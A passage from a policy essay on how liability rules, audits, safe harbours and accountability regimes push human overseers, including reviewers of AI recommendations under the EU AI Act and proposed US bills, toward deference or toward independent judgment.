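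Company law also suggests that a procedural judgment rule would lead to defensive paperwork. In *Smith v. Van Gorkom* (1985), Delaware's highest court refused to protect directors who had approved the sale of their company after a two-hour meeting, without properly studying what it was worth. Boards then became much keener to pay banks for written opinions that a price was fair. These opinions sometimes contain useful analysis, but directors also buy them to have something to show a court. An arbitrator under a procedural judgment rule might likewise write five pages explaining why the manufacturer can't have three more weeks. That would be wasteful, but the customer would still be better off than if the arbitrator had granted the extension.

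### Protecting doctors who follow guidelines

A guideline can settle in advance what counts as acceptable care by stating, for example, which head injuries don't need a scan. A safe harbour protects a doctor who followed the guideline from liability if the patient turns out to be a rare exception. In the formula, the safe harbour lowers the expected penalty for a refusal, provided that a guideline covers the case.

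In the 1990s, Maine let doctors in four specialties, including emergency medicine and obstetrics, join a state project and use their compliance with its guidelines as a defence in malpractice suits. Patients could not use the same guidelines to prove that a doctor had been careless. Doctors hardly ever raised the defence, and the project had no clear effect on malpractice claims or insurance premiums.

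A safe harbour can help only if a guideline covers the treatment and the doctor followed it, and many malpractice claims don't meet both conditions. Allen Kachalia and colleagues examined old claims from Oregon and concluded in 2014 that a safe harbour would seldom have changed who won. They saw more potential to improve patient safety, since doctors would have a new reason to follow guidelines and might injure fewer people.

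That doesn't rule out an effect on doctors' fears, because a doctor may feel safer without ever going to court. Some American states used to compare a doctor accused of negligence with other doctors in the same area, then switched to a national standard. Michael Frakes found in 2013 that the switch closed 30 to 50% of the gap between a state's use of various treatments and tests and the national average, whether the state had been above or below it. This gives some reason for optimism, because doctors seem to respond to what the law treats as normal care, which a good guideline would define.

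Frakes studied a change in the standard that applied to every doctor and every treatment, while Maine offered an optional defence based on a small set of guidelines. A broader safe harbour might therefore achieve more than Maine's did. It would need guidelines that state clearly when a test is unnecessary, because a guideline that only lists what to do doesn't protect a doctor who wants to do less.

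Guidelines go out of date, and the specialists who write them may earn money from the treatments they recommend. A doctor who can see that a patient needs something unusual may still follow the guideline because it is safer for the doctor, and would then be deferring to the guideline instead of to a demanding patient.

### Checking decisions that nobody appeals

All these rules make refusals less dangerous for the overseer. Another approach, which Prendergast's model supports, is to look for wrongful permissions. The Social Security Administration (SSA), the American agency that pays disability benefits, does this on a large scale. State agencies usually decide first whether an applicant is too disabled to work. Rejected applicants can appeal, but nobody appeals an award.

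Congress responded in 1980 by ordering the SSA to check a share of the state agencies' awards before paying them. The SSA must now check at least half, and it uses a statistical model to select the awards most likely to be wrong. It estimates in its reports to Congress that the checks save many times what they cost. The savings show that the checks catch mistakes, but not whether the officials who make the awards have become more careful or just more inclined to say no. The checks can also delay payment to people who do qualify, some of whom have no other income.

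The SSA went further than checking a sample of awards when it reviewed the administrative law judges who hear appeals from rejected applicants. It singled out judges who granted benefits in about 70% of their cases or more, and reviewed their decisions especially closely. The agency had some reason to worry about the judges' decisions. In a study of past cases in the early 1980s, the judges had awarded benefits in 64%, while the agency's own Appeals Council would have awarded them in 48% of the same cases.

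The judges' association sued. In 1984 a federal judge, Joyce Hens Green, found that the SSA had been so preoccupied with award rates that judges could reasonably feel pressure to deny more claims. She did not order the agency to stop, because it had already abandoned the targeting.

Targeting award rates puts a different kind of pressure on judges from checking awards. A judge whose awards are checked at random gets into trouble only for a wrong one. A judge whose award rate is under scrutiny has something to lose from every award, including the correct ones. Call that loss J, the mirror image of K. The threshold becomes

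(B + cD + K − J) / (2B + (c + a)D).

With B and D both at 1, K at zero and the usual rates of 90% and 10%, the threshold is 63% without J and 30% if J is 1. At 30%, a judge who thinks there is a 60% chance that the applicant qualifies would deny the claim. The SSA could produce this result without telling anyone to deny a deserving applicant.

Award rates can still help an agency detect serious wrongdoing. David Daugherty, an administrative law judge in West Virginia, decided 1,284 cases in the 2010 fiscal year and awarded benefits in all but four. He later admitted taking more than $600,000 in illegal payments from a lawyer who represented applicants. He acted for money rather than out of fear, but the applicants who benefited had no more reason to complain than if he had been afraid.

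A sensible compromise is to review a judge's cases when the judge's rate is unusual, but to criticise the judge only for mistakes found in those cases. The SSA has moved in this direction since about 2011 by reviewing a random sample of the judges' awards before paying them. Judges can't escape a random sample by denying a few more claims, so they have less reason to watch their totals.

### Judging how the overseer decided

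A reasonable refusal can turn out badly. A supervisor who punishes every bad result will punish careful overseers for bad luck, and they may protect themselves by choosing whichever option is less likely to lead to a complaint. The supervisor could instead judge whether the overseer considered the right evidence and reasoned sensibly, which psychologists call process accountability, as opposed to outcome accountability.

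In a 1999 review of research on accountability, the psychologists Jennifer Lerner and Philip Tetlock found that having to justify a decision makes people think harder only under certain conditions. People need to know before they make up their minds that they will have to explain themselves, without knowing which answer their audience prefers. The audience should be well informed, have a legitimate reason to ask, and care about accuracy and about how people reached their decision.

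That last condition matters most for deference. People who know what their audience thinks tend to adopt its view, which saves them from working out their own. The arbitrator in the production-line dispute knows exactly what the manufacturer wants, so having to justify a refusal to the manufacturer's lawyers is unlikely to improve the decision. Having to explain it to a court with no stake in the dispute might improve it.

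Process accountability should help a careful overseer because it removes the penalty for a mistake if the reasoning was sound. In the example with B and D both at 1, and no K, removing the penalty for honest mistakes lowers the threshold from 63% to 50%. The mock jurors in effect applied this kind of standard when they were more forgiving of a radiologist who had read the scan twice.

Later experiments complicate the case for making people justify their method rather than their results. In a 2011 study, Bart de Langhe and colleagues asked people to make predictions from several clues, and told them they would have to justify either their method or their results. Those who had to justify their method made better predictions when each clue counted separately, but not when the meaning of one clue depended on the others. Many of an overseer's decisions are of this second, harder kind. For example,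 a fourth request for more time usually suggests a delaying tactic, but not if the expert has just gone into hospital.

Outcome accountability can also work well when people get reliable feedback. Welton Chang, Tetlock and colleagues (2017) randomly assigned more than a thousand volunteers in a ten-month forecasting tournament to different kinds of accountability. Forecasters who answered for their accuracy did better than those who answered for their reasoning, and the difference grew over time. Those who answered for their reasoning were better at sharing useful knowledge. Forecasters who answered for both made more accurate forecasts than those who answered for their reasoning alone.

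Unlike forecasters, who eventually learn whether an event happened, an arbitrator who refuses an extension never learns what the missing report would have contained, and a benefits official seldom hears again about a wrongful award. Judging these overseers by outcomes mostly means judging them by complaints, which brings back the fear of challenge. Where a supervisor can find the right answer by investigating a sample of cases, as the SSA does, it makes more sense to judge overseers by results as well.

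Process accountability can itself make overseers deferential if they have to justify only their strict decisions. Silicon Valley Bank's supervisors felt they had to justify acting against the bank, but waiting did not require the same justification. If their superiors had asked for an equally careful explanation each time they left a known problem alone, the supervisors would have been much less comfortable choosing to gather more evidence.

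## How could liability for AI oversight avoid producing deference?

Lawmakers wrote most rules on immunity, safe harbours and audits for people who judge other people. The law for people who check AI systems is mostly new, postponed or still a proposal, so lawmakers can still avoid making deference the safest choice for these overseers.

### What European law asks of developers and employers

The EU's AI Act divides responsibility for human oversight between the developer of a "high-risk" AI system and the organisation that uses it, such as a hospital or benefits agency. In the European Commission's online edition of the Act, *Article 14* requires the developer to build the system so that a reviewer can understand its limits, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it. *Article 26* requires the organisation to choose reviewers with the necessary competence, training and authority, support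 them, and keep the system's logs for at least six months. Neither article places a duty on the reviewer personally.

Neither article applies yet. In July, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed both. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems that assess claims for public benefits, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products such as medical scanners. Public authorities have until August 2030 to bring systems already in use into compliance.

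Article 14 also requires the developer to help reviewers stay aware of automation bias. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, believe this is the first EU law to name a cognitive bias. They worry that developers will meet this requirement by just displaying a warning, although much of the bias comes from workload and other conditions that the deploying firm controls. They also point out that the law gives developers a reason to encourage too many overrides, because the deploying firm and the people affected bear the consequences of the wrong ones.

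Such a warning won't help a reviewer who defers out of fear. Article 26 might do more, because it requires reviewers to have "authority" and "support", and a reviewer who risks dismissal for each override hardly has either. Other readings of the article are possible, and no court can test this one until the article applies.

The EU's data protection regulation already gives firms some reason to worry about reviewers who always defer, because it restricts decisions based solely on automated processing. Laux and Ruschemeier explain that the EU's highest court, in a case about the German credit-scoring company SCHUFA, ruled that a decision can count as automated even though a person formally makes it, if the score in effect determines the result. A bank whose staff approve every recommendation could therefore break the law even though it has human reviewers.

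### Whom can an injured person sue?

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) revises the rules on liability for defective products and expressly includes software. It applies to products that reach the market after 8 December 2026. An injured person must prove that the system was defective and caused the harm, but not that the developer was careless. The directive covers only injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property, and loss of data that isn't used for work. A patient could therefore claim over a missed brain bleed, but an applicant who wrongly lost a benefit generally could not, because they lost only money.

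The developer can't reduce what it owes the patient by arguing that the radiologist should have caught the error. National law may still let the developer recover part of the money from the hospital or the radiologist, so the directive doesn't fully protect the reviewer. Each member state also has to write the directive into national law, and as of 4 December, Austria's government had not yet sent its bill to parliament (Januschewsky, 2026, *Neue Produkthaftung*).

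In 2022, the European Commission proposed a companion law, the AI Liability Directive, to make it easier to sue over careless conduct involving AI, but it withdrew the proposal in 2025. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* that Socialist and Green members of the European Parliament want a new liability law, while a leading centre-right member says the AI Act is enough. One of the Socialists, Brando Benifei, discusses the gaps left by the withdrawal in *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, an interview with Jahangir (2026).

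Reviving the old text would do little to help reviewers, because ordinary negligence law would still decide whether a reviewer is personally at fault. The text treated a doctor who acts on an AI's advice as raising no special legal difficulty, a view that Berz (2026) rejects in *Medical negligence in the age of statistically superior AI*.

Berz argues that under English law a doctor should not be liable merely for declining to follow an AI system, even one that is more accurate than doctors on average. A duty to follow it could arise only if the system was suitable for the patient, a body such as the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence had endorsed it, and the doctor could understand in clinical terms why it made the recommendation. Even then, the doctor could depart from the recommendation for a good clinical reason.

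This gives doctors considerable freedom, but they still need to explain a departure from an endorsed system, whereas following it is ordinarily good evidence of reasonable care. The extra burden makes sense if the system is usually right, but it can encourage deference, as a similar burden may have done among Silicon Valley Bank's supervisors.

### What American lawmakers have proposed

Selbst (2020) observes in *Negligence and AI's Human Users* that most AI tools help people make decisions in fields, such as medicine and financial advice, that US negligence law or something like it already covers. Three US bills introduced in 2025 would change whom an injured person could sue.

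Senator Cynthia Lummis's RISE Act would protect developers from lawsuits over errors that arise when doctors, lawyers and other professionals use their AI products. To qualify, developers would have to publish information about how their systems work and what they can't do. The professionals would remain liable. The bill comes close to writing Elish's moral crumple zone into law, although it would at least give professionals better information.

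The AI LEAD Act, by Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley, would instead let people sue developers over defective AI systems. A deploying firm would face the same liability if it substantially changed the system or deliberately misused it.

The original version of California's bill SB 813 would have let the state license private auditors to certify AI models. The developer of a certified model would have had a defence against lawsuits over injury or property damage.

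| Law or proposal | Who bears the main legal risk |
|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 | Developer and deploying firm |
| EU product liability directive | Developer |
| Ordinary negligence law | Deploying firm and individual reviewer |
| RISE Act | Professional who uses the AI |
| AI LEAD Act | Developer |
| SB 813, original version | Developers without a certificate, and auditors who could lose their licence |

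A safe harbour like SB 813's would give an auditor more to fear from refusing a certificate than from wrongly granting one. The certificate would be very valuable to developers, so an auditor that refuses one may lose the developer's business to a more lenient competitor, much as a rating agency can lose a borrower. If the auditor wrongly grants one, the people the model injures will find it harder to sue the developer, and may have no clear right to sue the auditor either.

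Letting victims sue careless auditors would reduce this imbalance, but auditors could respond as rating agencies did to the 2010 law, by becoming stricter without becoming more accurate. Another remedy is to stop developers from choosing their auditors. Esther Duflo and colleagues tested this in an experiment, published in 2013, with pollution auditors in the Indian state of Gujarat. They assigned auditors to factories at random, paid them from a central fund and rechecked some of their readings. These auditors were far less likely to report falsely that pollution was within the legal limit than auditors whom the factories chose and paid, and the factories they audited then polluted less. AI audits are harder to recheck than pollution readings, but the experiment supports the idea that auditors become firmer when the companies they judge can't replace them.

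### The case for keeping reviewers liable

*Advisory algorithms, automation bias and liability rules* (Obidzinski and Oytana, 2025) makes the economic argument for personal liability. In its model, a developer decides how accurate to make an AI system. A user buys the system's prediction and decides how much effort to put into judging the case. If the user decides wrongly, someone else is harmed.

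Suppose the user has to pay for all of that harm, and a more accurate system would save them an illustrative €100 in expected damages. The user will then pay up to €100 more for the better system, so the developer will improve it whenever doing so costs less than €100, which is also when the improvement is worth making for society. Since users pay for careless decisions, they also have the right incentive to think about each case. Full liability for the user is therefore the best rule in the model, as long as the user knows how accurate the system is.

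If users overestimate the system's accuracy, they make too little effort and the developer may choose the wrong level of accuracy. Making the developer share the liability can help. For example, when users overestimate how much they gain from each improvement, the developer spends too much on accuracy because users will overpay for it. A share of the liability makes the developer spend less, and users may be more attentive because the system is less accurate. Under other conditions, sharing the liability can make matters worse.

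In the model in Obidzinski and Oytana's *Advisory algorithms and liability rules* (2022), putting all the liability on the developer leads the human operator to stop exercising judgment, because the operator no longer has to pay for mistakes. A negligence rule generally does better in this model. The 2025 paper describes a negligence rule that would make the developer liable only if the system fell below a required standard of accuracy, but warns that courts may struggle to work out what accuracy was achievable or how much the developer did to reach it.

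Both papers are theoretical and test none of these rules on real reviewers. The user in their models also combines two roles that are usually separate in practice. For example, a hospital buys the AI system, and a radiologist who may have had no say in the purchase checks its output. Making the hospital liable would preserve its incentive to buy an accurate system, but the radiologist's effort in checking the output would depend on how the hospital treats her.

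The 2025 model also leaves out the fear that leads reviewers to defer. In the model, the user pays for the harm a decision causes, with no extra penalty for having disagreed with the AI. The model therefore supports making users pay for harmful decisions in general, but not a rule that mainly punishes overrides.

Berz gives a different reason for keeping doctors responsible, warning that if nobody clarifies who is accountable, real authority may pass from doctors to systems shaped by commercial incentives. A patient can ask a doctor to explain a decision and expect an answer based on the patient's own case. This is a reason to keep the doctor answerable, but a doctor can be answerable without paying damages personally, and an employer or insurer usually pays them already.

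Liability can also change what the reviewer sees. Yang (2025), in *Algorithmic Advice, Human Review, and Shared Liability*, models a developer and a reviewer who share the losses from mistakes. The developer knows the system's exact score for each case but decides what advice to pass on. Because a full review is burdensome for the reviewer, the developer does best by basing the advice on when the reviewer will open one, even if this means giving the same advice for cases with quite different scores. A reviewer who sees only "no further review needed" may not realize that the system was barely confident. Lawmakers who divide liability between developers and reviewers may therefore also need to require developers to show reviewers the score.

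### One reviewer under four liability rules

Suppose an AI system recommends paying a disability claim, and a benefits official can accept the recommendation or override it and reject the claim. If both errors do equal harm, the official should override when more than 50% sure that the applicant doesn't qualify. The refusal-threshold formula shows how far different rules would move the official from that threshold. The four rules compared here are simplified and the numbers are invented, although some rules resemble proposals in the literature or laws from other fields.

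Suppose the official's dislike of being wrong (B) is 1. Where the law punishes an error, the penalty (D) is 5 and follows 40% of the time, so the official expects to lose 2 for each such error. Every override also means 0.5 of trouble (K) for the official, 0.3 from writing out the reasons and 0.2 from answering a manager's questions. With no liability, the threshold is (1 + 0.5) / 2, or 75%.

| Rule | Expected penalty for a wrong override | Expected penalty for a wrong acceptance | How sure the official must be before overriding |
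|---|---|---|---|
| Liability for harmful overrides only | 2 | 0 | 88% |
| Equal liability for harmful acceptances | 2 | 2 | 58% |
| Agency liable, official immune unless in bad faith, random audits of accepted outputs | 0 | 0.5 | 60% |
| Protection for any decision with recorded reasons | 0 | 0 | 60% |

If officials are liable only for harmful overrides, an official who is 80% sure that an applicant doesn't qualify would still pay the claim when the AI recommends it. Lawmakers are unlikely to choose this rule deliberately, but a neutral law can work much the same way if only rejected applicants complain. Mock jurors also blamed a radiologist more for missing a bleed when she had overridden a correct AI flag.

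Overrides are often mistakes, as they were for most of the bail judges Angelova and colleagues studied, and that is the best defence of this rule. But an agency can reduce overrides by limiting the cases in which officials may make them. Making officials afraid to override deters good overrides as well as bad ones, and the agency still has to pay for a review that changes very little.

**Equal liability for harmful acceptances** leaves the threshold for overriding above 50%, because overriding still brings more trouble than accepting. Doubling the penalty for both errors lowers the threshold only from 58% to 55%, and gives the official even more reason to avoid deciding.

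The main weakness of equal liability is that it gives officials a reason to avoid deciding. Suppose an official loses 3 for a wrong decision either way, a further 0.5 for any override, and 1 for passing the case to a colleague. If the recommendation is wrong with probability p, the expected loss is 3p from accepting it and 3(1 − p) + 0.5 from overriding it. Both losses exceed 1 when the official is between 33% and 83% sure that the recommendation is wrong, so the official passes on every case in that range. With no liability, the official would never pass a case on, because accepting could not bring a loss greater than 1. A deadline or a ban on passing cases on would force a decision, but officials could still ask applicants for more documents.

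Liability that is equal on paper may also be unequal in practice, because applicants won't complain about being paid by mistake. If officials are penalized half as often for wrongly accepting the AI's recommendation as for wrongly overriding it, the threshold for overriding rises to 70%. The opposite can happen when the AI recommends rejecting a claim, because an applicant who is wrongly refused will complain. The same law could therefore make an official defer to the system's approvals and resist its rejections.

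**Liability can rest with the agency, combined with random audits.** The official then pays damages only if they acted in bad faith. The agency checks a random quarter of the recommendations that officials accept. Each mistake it finds leads to a poor performance review, which counts as a penalty of 2, so the expected penalty for accepting a mistaken recommendation is 0.5.

Rearranging the formula shows how much auditing would bring the threshold down to exactly 50%:

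(a − c)D = 2K.

The expected penalty for a wrong acceptance has to exceed the expected penalty for a wrong override by twice the trouble each override brings. With these numbers, the agency would have to audit half of all accepted recommendations. If it halved the trouble, for example by shortening the override form and asking fewer questions, it would need to audit only a quarter.

The strongest objection is that an employer can bring back the fear that the law removed. Legal immunity doesn't stop an agency from dismissing an official whose overrides cost it money. If the agency punishes wrong overrides as often and as severely as the law did under overrides-only liability, the threshold rises to 78% despite the audits. An employer can also discourage overrides without open threats. *AI assisted decision making and emerging tort liability* describes how heavy workloads and performance targets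 can make departing from a system slow, costly or bad for a career, until the system in effect makes the decisions.

A law could forbid employers to punish overrides made in good faith, but such punishment would be as hard to prove as it is for safety staff at AI companies. A regulator might do better to compare how employers treat officials who override often and those who rarely do, after adjusting for their accuracy. A pattern across hundreds of officials would be harder to explain away than one official's record.

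Another weakness of audits is that they need a right answer to compare the decision with. Laux and Ruschemeier give the example of an AI system that selects candidates for job interviews. Its developer states that each group's selection rate should be at least 80% of the highest group's rate. The system selects three of ten women and four of ten men, so the women's rate is 75% of the men's. This is unfair by the developer's standard, but the employer may consider it fair, and European discrimination law relies more on context than on such percentages. An auditor who marked the reviewer wrong for accepting the result would be imposing one of several reasonable standards.

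The Social Security Administration found that its Appeals Council was stricter than its judges on the same disability claims. An official who oversees an AI and expects an audit by someone as strict as the council may learn to predict the auditor's opinion, and so defer to the auditor instead of the AI.

One way to detect deference is to mix test cases with known answers into the overseers' work. Airport security does this by adding fake images of weapons to X-rays of real bags. A benefits agency could insert invented claims that clearly fail the rules, each with an AI recommendation to pay. This would catch officials who approve everything, but not those who defer only in difficult cases, where no one can be sure of the answer.

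Governments have tried parts of this arrangement separately. They have checked disability awards and partly protected emergency doctors from lawsuits, but there is no clear evidence that either measure made the decision-makers firmer.

**Protection for recorded reasons** makes an official who writes down reasons safe from liability whichever way they decide. If only overrides need reasons, the threshold is 75%, the same as with no liability. If acceptances need them too, the official no longer saves the 0.3 effort of writing by giving way, and the threshold falls to 60%.

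Berz wants doctors to record how they accepted, modified or set aside an AI's output, but their reasons would still have to be medically defensible. Missing records could count against a hospital. Berz cites an English case in which the court treated a worker's evidence about noise more favourably because the employer had failed to carry out noise measurements that the law required. In another case, the court did not hold a missing call log against the defendant, because the defendant had no duty to keep it. In EU countries, Article 26's logging requirement would strengthen a patient's case in such a dispute, but the system's automatic logs don't necessarily show what the reviewer thought.

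Recorded reasons can easily become boilerplate. If the software offers a button that inserts "I have reviewed the evidence and agree with the recommendation", accepting the recommendation takes no effort again and the threshold returns to 75%. An official who overrides will probably still have to write something specific, because a manager is more likely to read the reasons for an override than for an acceptance. Chatbots make this worse, since they can produce a fluent explanation for either decision in seconds.

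Laux and Ruschemeier suggest that experts could check decision times for signs of inattention. An official who accepts 40 claims in ten minutes has not considered them properly, whatever written reasons the official gives. But a deferential official may spend 20 minutes on a claim, conclude that it should fail, and then write a convincing explanation for paying it. To catch this, the software could have officials enter their own decision before they see the AI's recommendation. An official who rejects a claim and then accepts the AI's recommendation to pay it would have to explain the change. Judging the claim first might also protect the official from blame, as it protected the radiologist in the mock-jury experiment.

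Small changes to the invented numbers would change the ranking of equal liability, audits and recorded reasons, so they can't be used to choose the best rule. They are more useful for showing how two rules could work together. If officials had to write reasons for every decision, the agency could bring the threshold down to 50% by auditing 20% of accepted recommendations instead of half. An agency could test the combination by applying it to randomly chosen officials and keeping the rest under the existing rules. It would need to count the cases that officials pass on or delay as well as their overrides, since an official who is afraid to decide may follow neither the AI's recommendation nor their own judgment.
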